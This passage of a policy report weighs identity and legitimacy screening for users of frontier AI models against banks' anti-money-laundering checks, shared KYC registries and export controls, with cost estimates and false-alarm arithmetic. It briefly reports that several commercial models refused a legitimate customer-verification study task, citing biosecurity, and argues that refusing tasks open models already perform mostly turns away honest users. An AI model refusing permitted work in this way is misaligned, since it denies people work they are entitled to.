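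These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that the lag halved between October and December. A model can be closer to the frontier in general than in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public tests.

The lag also changes from day to day. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The next strong open release could shorten the lag immediately.

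If the US Commerce Department had kept its June 12 ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 in force, it would have withheld that level of general ability from foreigners for less than five months. By Raschka's dates, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the general index, by November 4. The ban might have delayed foreigners' access to comparable cyber abilities for longer, since open models seem to trail further behind in that field.

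Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that are publicly available. The models that need the most screening, such as GPT-6 Cyber, are not on general sale, and companies may have others that they haven't released. Open models could be much further behind those. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, said GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

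### What a few months are worth

Freely available models trail the best restricted ones by a few months, so some people conclude that restricting access is pointless. Lawfare argued in June that these models were already extremely useful for parts of a cyberattack, and agreed with warnings that "the genie is out of the bottle". For those tasks, refusing users mostly inconveniences honest ones, because an attacker can use a freely available model instead.

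AISI sees the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who have the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, screening is worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets every restricted ability, provided that defenders use that time.

The best test so far is Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that the open model GLM-5.3 has since matched it. Lambert could find little public evidence of harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and argues that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open from the start. If so, restricting Mythos achieved little.

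By October 30, Lambert was less confident. Many critical software flaws had come to light that month, and emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert still expected the industry to cope, but at considerable expense. It is unclear from this episode whether the restriction helped. Many of the disclosures presumably came from defenders using their head start as intended, and nobody can observe how October would have gone if attackers had had the same model since April.

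Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. So by October, a model that anyone can download was giving the kind of help that OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 had refused in the React example.

Deployers should therefore keep revising what they restrict. Once an open model can do a task well, a closed model's refusal protects almost nobody and still risks turning away a legitimate user. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction with its looser terms for an older model.

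The case for patience is weaker outside cybersecurity. AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other abilities. A few months may be worth less in biology, where defenders cannot protect a population with a software update.

Even in cybersecurity, the value of the interval depends on how quickly defenders get access. If they can fix a fifth of the remaining flaws in hospital software each month, they would fix about half in three months and about three-quarters in six and a half. But they can start only when a deployer approves them. If the open-weight lag is three months and the six-person security firm waits two months for a decision, it has one month left to use the model before attackers have something similar.

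## What does repeated checking cost, and whom does it shut out?

Screening can take two months. Deployers also have to pay for the checks, applicants fill in forms and submit the same documents repeatedly, and some legitimate users give up or are refused. A shared check would reduce some of these burdens but could make others worse.

### Four checks or one

Suppose N organizations each apply to n deployers, and one check costs c. If every deployer checks alone, the total cost is N × n × c. If the deployers share a single check, it is N × c + F, where F is the fixed cost of running the shared service. Sharing therefore saves money if:

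F < N × (n − 1) × c

Nobody has published the real figures for AI, so these are assumptions: 50,000 organizations, each checked by four deployers at $200 a check. Separate checks would cost $40 million. Checking each organization once would cost $10 million plus F, the cost of the shared system itself, so sharing would save money if F were below $30 million.

The simplest checks cost far less than $200. Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* (2026) found that matching a selfie to an ID mostly costs between 25 cents and $4, though Trust Swiftly sells such checks itself. Persona, which OpenAI uses, charges $250 a month on its basic plan for up to 500 checks and $1.50 for each extra one, according to its *Plans Overview*. Didit, another vendor, charges from $2 to verify a business.

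These services establish that a person or company exists. Judging whether it has a good reason for its request takes staff time. The best figures on this come from companies that sell synthetic DNA, which must decide who may order sequences resembling those of dangerous pathogens. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, timed two specialists who researched customers in public records. They took 15.6 minutes per customer, or $14.04 at $54 an hour. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for each order that needs a legitimacy check, but notes that some companies report $20.

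With 50,000 organizations and four deployers, the most that a shared service could cost depends heavily on which of these checks it replaces:

| Cost of one check | What it pays for | Upper limit on F |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | Automated checks of one person and one company | $525,000 |
| $14.04 | About 16 minutes of research in public records | $2.1 million |
| €100 | Following up a flagged DNA order, on RAND's assumption | €15 million |
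| $200 | Almost four hours of staff time at $54 an hour | $30 million |

Half a million dollars would pay for a few employees but hardly for a secure national service. The large savings come from sharing the judgment about purpose, which deployers have most reason to keep making themselves. If they shared half of each $200 check and repeated the other half themselves, the limit on F would fall from $30 million to $15 million. The limit would also fall if most organizations wanted only one or two models. With an average of 1.5 applications each, sharing even the complete $200 check would be worthwhile only if F were below $5 million.

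### What applicants pay

Deployers' accounts leave out the applicant's time. If each application took five hours of an employee's time at $50 an hour, the 50,000 organizations would spend $50 million applying to four deployers each, or $12.5 million applying once. On these assumptions, sharing would save applicants more than it saved deployers.

Applicants also have to disclose the same information repeatedly. In *Know Your Researcher Bio*, a prototype for a portable credential, Chew (2026) describes how researchers go through a separate file review for each DNA supplier and biological AI tool. A large university may have staff to prepare these files, but an independent researcher has to take time away from research to do it.

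The six-person security firm can apply to four deployers on the same day and start work with whichever approves it first, so delay does not multiply in the same way. A shared service would have one queue, so a backlog would hold up every applicant.

Some legitimate users never gain access. RAND's analysis counts "research loss", the value of legitimate work that people delay, change, abandon or move abroad because of screening. No comparable estimate exists for AI, but the loss could be large. If 2 percent of the 50,000 organizations gave up, and each lost $10,000 worth of security work, the total would be $10 million, the same as the cost of checking every organization once.

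RAND estimates that mandatory DNA screening in the EU would bring €6 of benefits for every €1 spent, mainly by preventing rare disasters. The ratio for screening AI users is probably lower because, unlike DNA, open-weight models can be downloaded, even by an impostor whom every deployer refuses.

### What the extra checks buy

One argument for repeated checks is that a second reviewer may notice something the first one missed. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, by the US standards agency NIST, describes an accidental test of this. In June 2025, NIST ordered DNA containing fragments of the smallpox virus and its relatives to help develop diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order, so NIST sent the same order to other suppliers to see what they would do. Nine of the twelve orders led to follow-up questions. Three went through without any, and NIST says the supplier may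 not have screened for dangerous sequences, may have judged these ones safe, or may have recognized NIST as a legitimate customer.

A second check adds little if it relies on the same methods as the first, for example when both use the same identity vendor. Acelas and colleagues tested ten AI setups on PathoSense Labs, an invented company whose web address ended in .org. A real Belgian company has the same address ending in .com. Eight of the ten setups confused the two, and most used accurate information about the real company to clear the fake one.

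Competition is a better argument for separate checks. A deployer that takes three months to answer may lose customers to a faster rival, while a single registry would have no rival. A firm wrongly refused by one deployer can also apply to another. If the firm has a hospital test booked for next week, that second chance could be worth far more than the $600 its three extra checks cost. But deployers can compete by asking fewer questions too, and RAND warns that suppliers who screen carefully may face higher costs and slower deliveries than those who don't.

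### A hundred impostors in a million

Impostors are probably rare among applicants, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a million people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check flags 90 percent of the malicious applicants but also 1 percent of the legitimate ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious applicants | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 legitimate applicants | 9,999 | 989,901 |

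Only one in 112 flagged applicants is malicious. A deployer that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 111 legitimate users for each malicious one, so someone has to review each flag.

If each human review took four hours at $54 an hour, the reviews would cost about $2.2 million. Automated checks on all one million applicants would cost $1.5 million at Persona's list price of $1.50 each, or $300,000 at the 30 cents that Trust Swiftly mentions for very large volumes, so human review would be the largest expense. If each review took only 16 minutes, the reviews would cost about $142,000, less than the automated checks at either price.

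DNA suppliers' experience suggests that reviews often take longer than that. *AI to screen DNA orders*, by Acelas and colleagues, cites company reports that a flagged order can take trained staff several hours, and a 2015 estimate that following up flagged orders took 87 percent of all screening time. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, on the US framework for screening DNA orders, reports that many commenters on the framework considered manual review of false alarms the greatest cost, because it needs expert staff. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while screening the sequence costs 53 pence.

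Centralization would reduce the number of reviews but not the proportion of false alarms. If all one million people applied to four deployers with equally accurate checks, reviewers would examine about 40,000 flags in total. A central registry would have about 10,000, but its reviewers would still examine 112 flags for every impostor, and paying them would still be the main cost. They would also make mistakes. If they wrongly refused 2 percent of the legitimate people they reviewed, they would turn away about 200, more than the total number of impostors.

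AI can make the reviews cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave five AI models and the two specialists profiles of 41 researchers, with simulated orders for DNA from dangerous organisms. The screeners had to check each researcher's employer, email address and relevant work, and search a sanctions list. The best model made the right decision about whether to flag a problem 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for the specialists. With a person still making the final decision, the cost fell from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. (Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not take part because they often refused the task, citing biosecurity concerns.)

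All the models came out before November 2025, so current ones may do better. But these costs don't include corresponding with the customer. Every researcher in the sample also had some public record, and the savings are likely to be smaller for applicants who have none.

### Legitimate users who look suspicious

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, looked at who these applicants might be. For the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, they interviewed six developers and funders who had restricted access to biological resources or considered it. They then interviewed 15 people about a draft plan and held a workshop in September 2025. They report that tests of legitimacy often favor users at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement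 of refusal rates, and nearly all the named participants work for American or European organizations. Still, the kinds of evidence that checkers request make the bias easy to believe:

| Evidence | Legitimate users who may lack it |
|---|---|
| Institutional email address | Independent researchers, and university staff who use personal accounts |
| Publications | Students, technicians and many company employees |
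| Biosafety officer's approval | Start-ups, community laboratories and some well-known institutes |
| Grant documents | People who fund their own work |
| Informative website | New companies and poorly funded institutions |

IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit, wrote a standard form for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. An early draft asked established institutions for a biosafety official's signature, but IBBIS then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026, *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*). For customers without such a process, the form now recommends at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration or biosafety training.

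Personal email addresses are harder to judge. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use them, even at well-established universities. Acelas and colleagues, however, expected screeners to flag personal addresses, and counted it as an error when AI models failed to do so for otherwise reputable researchers in China. Flagging every personal address would create false alarms about honest researchers, but accepting them too readily would let an impostor claim a university post without access to the university's email.

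One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted a person, rather than software, to weigh such evidence. That would help unusual applicants but also make them the most expensive to check. If a deployer expects to earn $100 from a small customer and the check would cost $200, it saves money by refusing the customer unchecked. The six-person security firm could lose access this way even if nobody suspected it of anything. If four deployers split the $200, each would pay $50, and checking the firm would be worthwhile. A shared check might therefore admit some legitimate users whom separate deployers would not bother to review.

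Carter and Butchello also suggest asking for less evidence from users who access a tool through its host's servers instead of downloading it, because the host can monitor them. Downloading a medium-risk tool would require a verified identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason to use it, while using it through the host would require only working contact details and a credible affiliation. The lighter check would still exclude some people, but far fewer.

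### When the deployer is small

Fixed costs per applicant are highest for deployers with few applicants. Persona's $250 monthly fee comes to 50 cents per check for a company that screens 500 people a month and $25 for one that screens ten. Staff and lawyers cost much more. If a deployer spent $200,000 a year on them, it would pay $20 per applicant if it had 10,000 applicants that year and $2,000 if it had 100.

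Smaller organizations told Carter and Butchello about the cost of cloud hosting and of lawyers to write license agreements. These organizations would also need staff to verify users for as long as the tool was available, which is difficult for a university laboratory whose members leave every few years. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access. A small deployer that cannot afford this may withhold a useful tool, release it openly, or run an ineffective check.

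AEI's *Competitive Compliance* argues that mandatory screening would put DNA suppliers on an equal footing, and that free software has made compliance much cheaper. This software is less useful for screening AI users, because much of it compares DNA sequences and cannot tell a deployer whether a hospital authorized a test. A uniform rule would also impose many of the same fixed costs on a company with 100 applicants as on one with 10,000.

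Carter and Butchello propose that funders pay for shared platforms that host tools and verify users on behalf of small developers. But their interviewees warned that some foreign users might struggle to take part in a platform run by the US government. One also said that some scientists might be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

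## What does anti-money-laundering screening show?

For decades, anti-money-laundering rules have required thousands of banks to check their customers, so the banks' record is the longest test of screening by private firms under state supervision. Feldman and colleagues modeled their plan for biological AI tools on this system. As far as anyone can measure, most criminal money still gets through, and banks have closed some honest customers' accounts because of the rules.

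### Every bank checks, and the state supervises

The US system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. In 1989 a group of governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight the laundering of drug money, and it now sets the international standards. Banks had long resisted a duty to investigate their customers, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), but Congress imposed one after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

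Under *Title 31* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank must get a customer's name, address and identification number, and an individual's date of birth, before it opens an account. It then has a "reasonable" time to verify these details and compare the name with official lists of suspected terrorists. It must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

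The state's main jobs are to publish the exclusion lists (including sanctions lists), to receive banks' reports of suspicious activity through FinCEN, and to punish lapses. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). But no official approves ordinary customers. Each bank decides for itself whether to accept someone who isn't on an exclusion list, and a person refused by one bank can apply to another.

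A central office can also tell banks what to look for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FinCEN published warning signs of sanctions evasion. It later examined 7,000 reports and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials or people under sanctions. Most of those mentioned FinCEN's earlier guidance. AI companies share some warning signs with one another, but no public office collects what they suspect and sends back advice in this way.

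A US bank may rely on another institution's identity check instead of repeating it if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other institution, and that institution certifies every year that it is doing the work. FATF's Recommendation 17 allows similar reliance but leaves the final responsibility with the bank that relies on the check. US regulators, however, have said since 2003 that a bank that meets the conditions isn't responsible for the other institution's mistakes in identifying customers.

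Any scheme in which AI companies accept each other's checks has to settle whether a company remains responsible for a check that another company did. If it does, it may repeat the check, which would lose most of the savings. If it doesn't, it has less reason to care whether its partner is careful.

### How much criminal money does screening stop?

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the most pessimistic well-known estimate, that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted.

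These numbers are rough because officials can count what they seize but have to guess how much criminal money exists. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent from 2011 and a Europol estimate of 1.1 percent from 2016. The Europol figure is more than ten times Pol's but still leaves almost 99 percent of criminal money untouched.

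The cost of this screening is also uncertain. A much-cited figure of $274 billion for 2022 comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. The figure covers financial crime compliance in general, and banks often cannot separate the cost of money-laundering checks from that of other controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 11 banks and found that their compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. The three smallest banks each spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest each spent less than 1 percent. Eleven banks are too few to support a national estimate, but the pattern suggests that screening AI users could also burden small deployers more than large ones.

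More fundamentally, these estimates leave out deterrence. A system that deterred every money launderer would intercept nothing and score zero. Judge and Kashyap add that an ineffective system could still seize large sums if there were enough crime. The share of money intercepted is therefore a poor measure of how much crime the rules prevent, and nobody has a good estimate of the amount prevented.

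How much the rules deter criminals also depends on what they can do without a bank. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, models a criminal's decision to launder money, accounting for how useful the money is before laundering. A drug dealer who can pay suppliers in cash loses less when banks become stricter than one who wants to buy a house. Similarly, attackers who can use an open-weight model lose little if a deployer refuses them.

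Estimates of money intercepted also leave out the value of bank records as evidence. In a GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six law enforcement agencies, 72 percent had used banks' reports in existing investigations from 2015 to 2018. The US tax agency's criminal investigation arm reported in 2023 that, in more than 83 percent of the cases it recommended for prosecution over three years, the main suspect appeared in a related filing. Prison sentences in those cases averaged 38 months.

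The 83 percent figure may overstate the filings' importance, because it doesn't show whether a filing started the case or whether prosecutors would have lost without it. Some filings are routine reports of cash payments above $10,000, a threshold Congress has never raised for inflation. Still, investigators clearly use these records often. An AI company that verified its users could give investigators similar records after an attack, if it could connect the attack to an account.

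Judge and Kashyap conclude that the system is much better than no rules but falls far short of what it could achieve. That seems fair, though a more precise judgment is hard when officials disagree about what they want. For *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the European Union what the policy's goal was. Some wanted to reduce money laundering, while others named drug crime, tax evasion, the confiscation of assets or compliance with FATF's recommendations. A government that wants AI companies to screen users should choose a measure of success before it begins.

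### Why fear of fines produces too many reports

US financial institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Part of the increase came from new duties on businesses other than banks, and some of it may reflect more fraud or better software. Banks may also be filing reports to protect themselves. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate and Senate majority leader.

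Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how this can happen. A bank examines a transfer and gets an imperfect sign of whether it is money laundering. The bank can file a report, but the short form cannot convey everything it knows, so the government learns little more than that the bank was suspicious. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that is later prosecuted, but never for filing a needless report.

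Suppose a report costs the bank c. Let p be the chance that the transfer is money laundering, given what the bank has seen, let I be the chance that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transfer, and let F be the fine. The bank saves money by reporting whenever:

p × I × F > c

In this invented example, one transfer in 100 is money laundering, and the bank's sign is right 90 percent of the time. Laundering then accounts for 8.3 percent of the transfers that look suspicious and 0.11 percent of those that look innocent. A report costs $50, and the government discovers the truth about 10 percent of unreported transfers.

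| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Below $6,000 | Reports nothing |
| $6,000 to $446,000 | Reports the transfers that look suspicious |
| Above $446,000 | Reports every transfer |

Raising fines for failing to report suspicious transfers increases prosecutions at first. But if fines keep rising, the bank eventually reports everything. The government then cannot tell which transfers worried the bank, so the reports are as uninformative as no reports at all, and prosecutions fall back.

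In the model, the government should put more effort into finding crimes that do more harm. That raises I, so a smaller fine is enough to make the bank report. Lawmakers would probably be tempted instead to set very large fines for an AI company that missed a future bioterrorist. The company could protect itself by reporting every biologist who asked about a virus. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report, because each extra report makes the others less informative.

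US data from the time fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. From 1997 to 2000, banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year than the year before. From 2001 to 2004, the annual increase was about 45,000. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. This doesn't prove that the extra reports caused the decline, since prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after September 11.

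Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore be useful, at least at the level the Italian authorities applied.

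US and European regulators have tried to reduce useless reporting with a "risk-based approach", in which banks concentrate on their riskier customers, as Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues describe in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*. US reports still more than doubled between 2014 and 2022. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed to put more weight on whether a bank's program gets results. FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The Federal Reserve has similarly proposed to focus on "significant or systemic" failures. Both proposals would give banks less reason to report out of fear.

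### When banks drop whole groups of customers

A bank can also protect itself by closing accounts. Dropping a whole category of customers instead of judging each one is called "de-risking", and it often affects charities that work in war zones, businesses that send migrants' money home, and small banks in poor countries.

A GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers may have been criminals, so the figure does not measure wrongful refusals. The effect on honest people is clearer in the case of Merchants Bank of California, which by most estimates handled the majority of the money that people in the United States sent to Somalia. In February 2015, it closed the accounts of Somali money-transfer companies. This affected families in Somalia who depended on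 that money for food and school fees, even though no bank had examined those families and found a reason to refuse them.

The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to turn customers away. It might also be the main factor when an AI deployer refuses a small security firm without checking it. Strict rules make the problem worse, because they raise the cost of keeping a customer but impose no penalty for turning one away.

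Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective controls, civil liberties and access to banking. They believe the present system is so inefficient that reforms could improve all three before any trade-off became necessary. One fairly easy improvement is to give customers better explanations. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. But regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may discuss the facts behind the report, ask about the source of funds, and say that it restricted an account over suspected fraud. An AI company could do at least as much for an applicant it suspected.

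### Attempts to pool the checks

Banks have often tried to reduce repeated checks, but US rules have made them check who owns a company or other legal entity each time it opens an account, even if the bank has checked the same owners before. FinCEN estimates that these customers open about 5.46 million accounts a year at 14,554 institutions, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026). In November 2026, FinCEN proposed ending the repeat checks for existing customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures US bank deposits, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on greater threats.

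Sharing checks between banks has been harder:

| Scheme | What participants shared | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's central KYC registry, from 2016 | Customers' identity records | Still running | The law requires financial firms to take part |
| Invidem, from 2019 | Information on business customers of six Nordic banks | Closed after a few years | It never became commercially viable |
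| Singapore's KYC utility | Checks on bank customers | Abandoned in 2018 before launch | It would have cost more than it saved |
| COSMIC in Singapore, from 2024 | Warnings about suspicious business customers | Still running | A law permits narrowly limited sharing |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, from 2020 | Payment data from five banks | Began winding down in July 2024 | It conflicted with a new EU regulation |

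India's registry comes closest to a central register of verified identities. A financial firm checks a new customer and uploads the record, and the customer receives a 14-digit number. The next firm uses that number to download the record, and generally may not ask for the same documents again. It may do so if the details have changed, if it needs to confirm the identity or address, or if the customer poses a higher risk. These exceptions are sensible, but they let a cautious bank repeat much of the work. The registry holds hundreds of millions of records of uneven quality, and in February 2025 India's finance minister promised an overhaul.

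Invidem had no such legal duty behind it. Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank set it up to collect information about their business customers once and supply it to each bank. They had to agree on which questions to ask, but they worked in several countries, had different customers and interpreted the rules differently. Each extra question that one bank insisted on made the shared service more expensive, and if a question was left out, some bank might still have to ask it separately.

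The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with local and foreign banks on Singapore's first shared utility for customer checks. They dropped the plan when they found that the utility would cost more than it saved. Singapore is small and has a capable regulator, so a shared check among AI companies in many countries might be even harder to set up.

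The regulator then tried a narrower system, COSMIC, which lets six large banks request or share information about a business customer whose behavior raises enough warning signs of a serious financial crime. It covers the misuse of shell companies, fraud in trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank has to make its own assessment and may not drop a customer solely because of what it learns through COSMIC. A similar rule would make pooled revocation among AI companies less dangerous for honest users.

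The Dutch scheme went further and pooled the transactions themselves. The five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, and wanted to find patterns that no single bank could see. A gang might pass money through accounts at all five, and each account would look normal on its own. AI companies have the same problem when an attacker splits a job between their models.

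O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024) reported that the banks considered the scheme incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation. The regulation permits information-sharing partnerships, but joint monitoring of all customers' payments would exceed its limits. Even so, according to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), the new EU rules leave more room for sharing than the Dutch had before. The banks may therefore be able to cooperate on suspicious customers, in an arrangement closer to COSMIC.

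Both surviving schemes are backed by legislation. Five cases are too few to prove that legislation is essential, and the Dutch scheme failed partly because of a law. But AI companies that plan to pool their checks should not assume that projected savings will be enough to keep a scheme going, or that they can share users' records first and settle the legal basis later.

### What happened to registers of company owners

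Banks have to find out who owns a business customer, and an official register of owners could make that much easier. The case for a register became stronger in 2016, when journalists published stories from the Panama Papers, a leak of more than 11 million documents from a law firm that set up shell companies. Some of the companies were legitimate, but others hid money from tax authorities. Governments in 24 jurisdictions later recovered at least $1.36 billion.

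Congress ordered a US register of company owners in January 2021, and companies began reporting to FinCEN in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped requiring reports from companies formed in the United States. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, only certain companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they have to report only their non-US owners.

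The change removed a database that banks had hoped to use (Sanneh 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*) but kept their own duty to identify owners (Sanneh 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). The government abandoned most of the central check and left thousands of banks to do the same work separately.

Under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, data centers are expected to look for indirect Chinese ownership, but a Delaware company with a Chinese owner no longer has to report that owner to FinCEN. A data center can ask the company and look for other evidence, though a false answer is now harder to catch.

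The European Union kept its registers but limited who can read them. A 2018 directive had opened them to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision because it interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries then closed their registers to the public, though authorities and banks kept their access. A 2024 directive opened them again to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and gave member states until July 2026 to put this into national law.

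The European compromise is a more promising model for a register of AI users than full publication or abolition, because AI companies need to check applicants but the public does not. The US experience shows the risk of relying on a government register. A later administration could remove it, and any deployers that had replaced their own checks with it would have to rebuild them quickly.

### Checking customers whom the bank never meets

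Banks often handle payments for other banks' customers, which is called correspondent banking. For example, a small Kenyan bank with no branch in the United States may open an account with a large New York bank and use it to send dollars for its customers. The New York bank sees the payments and usually the names attached to them, but it relies on the Kenyan bank to know who the customers are.

Under FATF's Recommendation 13, the New York bank must learn about its partner's business and reputation, assess the partner's controls against money laundering, get approval from its own senior managers, and establish which bank is responsible for what. It doesn't have to repeat the identity check on every Kenyan customer. If those customers can use the New York account directly, the New York bank must be satisfied that its partner has checked them and can supply the information on request. It must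 not deal with shell banks, which have no real presence in any country and no effective supervision.

The arrangement can fail badly. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank for customers outside Estonia, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet countries. Much of it was suspicious. JPMorgan Chase stopped handling the branch's dollar payments in 2013, but the money kept flowing because another correspondent bank, Deutsche Bank, handled them until 2015. In 2022, Danske Bank pleaded guilty in a US court to deceiving American banks about the branch's customers and controls.

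Correspondent banks have since become more cautious. The number of active correspondents fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Money laundering was only one reason for the decline. When a correspondent leaves, every customer of the smaller bank it served can lose access to dollars.

AI resellers are in a similar position to the Kenyan bank. A developer could copy the New York bank by examining how each reseller checks its users, requiring resellers to provide information about suspicious users on request, and cutting off those that do not cooperate. Anonymous proxy services would be equivalent to shell banks, and an honest reseller would have to refuse them as customers.

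The Kenyan bank has a regulator that can inspect its records and punish it. An AI reseller usually has no such regulator, so the developer has little to rely on beyond a contract and what it can learn from the traffic. OpenAI's scrambled user identifiers let it block one person on a reseller's product, but they don't give it a name, which a bank would normally expect with a payment.

### Where money and model answers differ

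A payment usually leaves a record at both ends. If the sender's bank misses something, the recipient's bank may notice it, and investigators can later compare the two banks' records. A model's answer may leave a record only with the deployer, because an impostor can copy an exploit into a file and send it to a ransomware gang without involving another company that has a duty to check it. If the deployer kept no records, nobody else can supply them.

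Some money can also be recovered, because a bank can freeze an account and a court can return stolen funds. The US Justice Department's program against corrupt foreign officials had recovered, or helped to recover and return, about $1.7 billion by the end of 2021. An exploit can't be taken back once a gang has it. A software company may be able to make it useless by repairing the flaw, if it finds out in time and its customers install the repair, but there is no equivalent repair for dangerous biological instructions.

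Money launderers generally need to keep using the banking system, which gives banks many chances to catch them. Takáts recounts that Stephen Saccoccia laundered up to $550 million for two Colombian drug cartels before his prosecution in 1993. An attacker may need a cyber model for only one afternoon. Monitoring can still catch him in that time, but a bank's method of waiting months for a suspicious pattern to build up would be much too slow.

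Terrorist financing is probably the better comparison for rare but disastrous misuse of AI. The September 11 attackers transferred about $500,000, while some $7 billion in Russian funds passed through the Bank of New York in a laundering case that ended in 1999. The attackers' sum was small and could have come from a legal source, so banks had little reason to find the money itself suspicious. Stopping one such transfer could matter more than stopping a billion dollars of ordinary fraud, so the share of criminal money that banks intercept is a poor measure of their success against terrorist financing.

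AI companies have one large advantage over banks. A bank sees an amount, two names and perhaps a short description, and has to infer what the money is for, whereas a deployer that keeps records can read the request. The poor results of bank screening are therefore a weaker argument against monitoring by deployers than against identity checks alone. Compute providers are in a position closer to a bank's, because they normally know what a customer is billed but not what the customer is running.

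## What do export controls and pathogen controls show?

Banks open most accounts without government approval, but under export controls, a seller of sensitive goods may need a government license for a particular sale before shipping anything. In biology, the US government assesses each person who wants to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, while companies that sell synthetic DNA mostly decide for themselves whom to supply.

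### How an export gets approved

Suppose a server manufacturer in California receives an order for AI servers from a company in Malaysia. The manufacturer first classifies the servers by finding the entry on the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods that matches their technical features. The classification and the destination determine whether the sale needs a license. Most ordinary goods can go to most countries without one.

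The manufacturer then compares the buyer, the final user and any intermediaries with the government's restricted-party lists. One of these, the Entity List, began in 1997 as a measure against nuclear proliferation and now covers many other threats. According to a rule in the Federal Register (2025), officials can list an organization if "specific and articulable facts" give them reasonable cause to believe that it endangers US national security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on each entry. It can add an entry by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change one.

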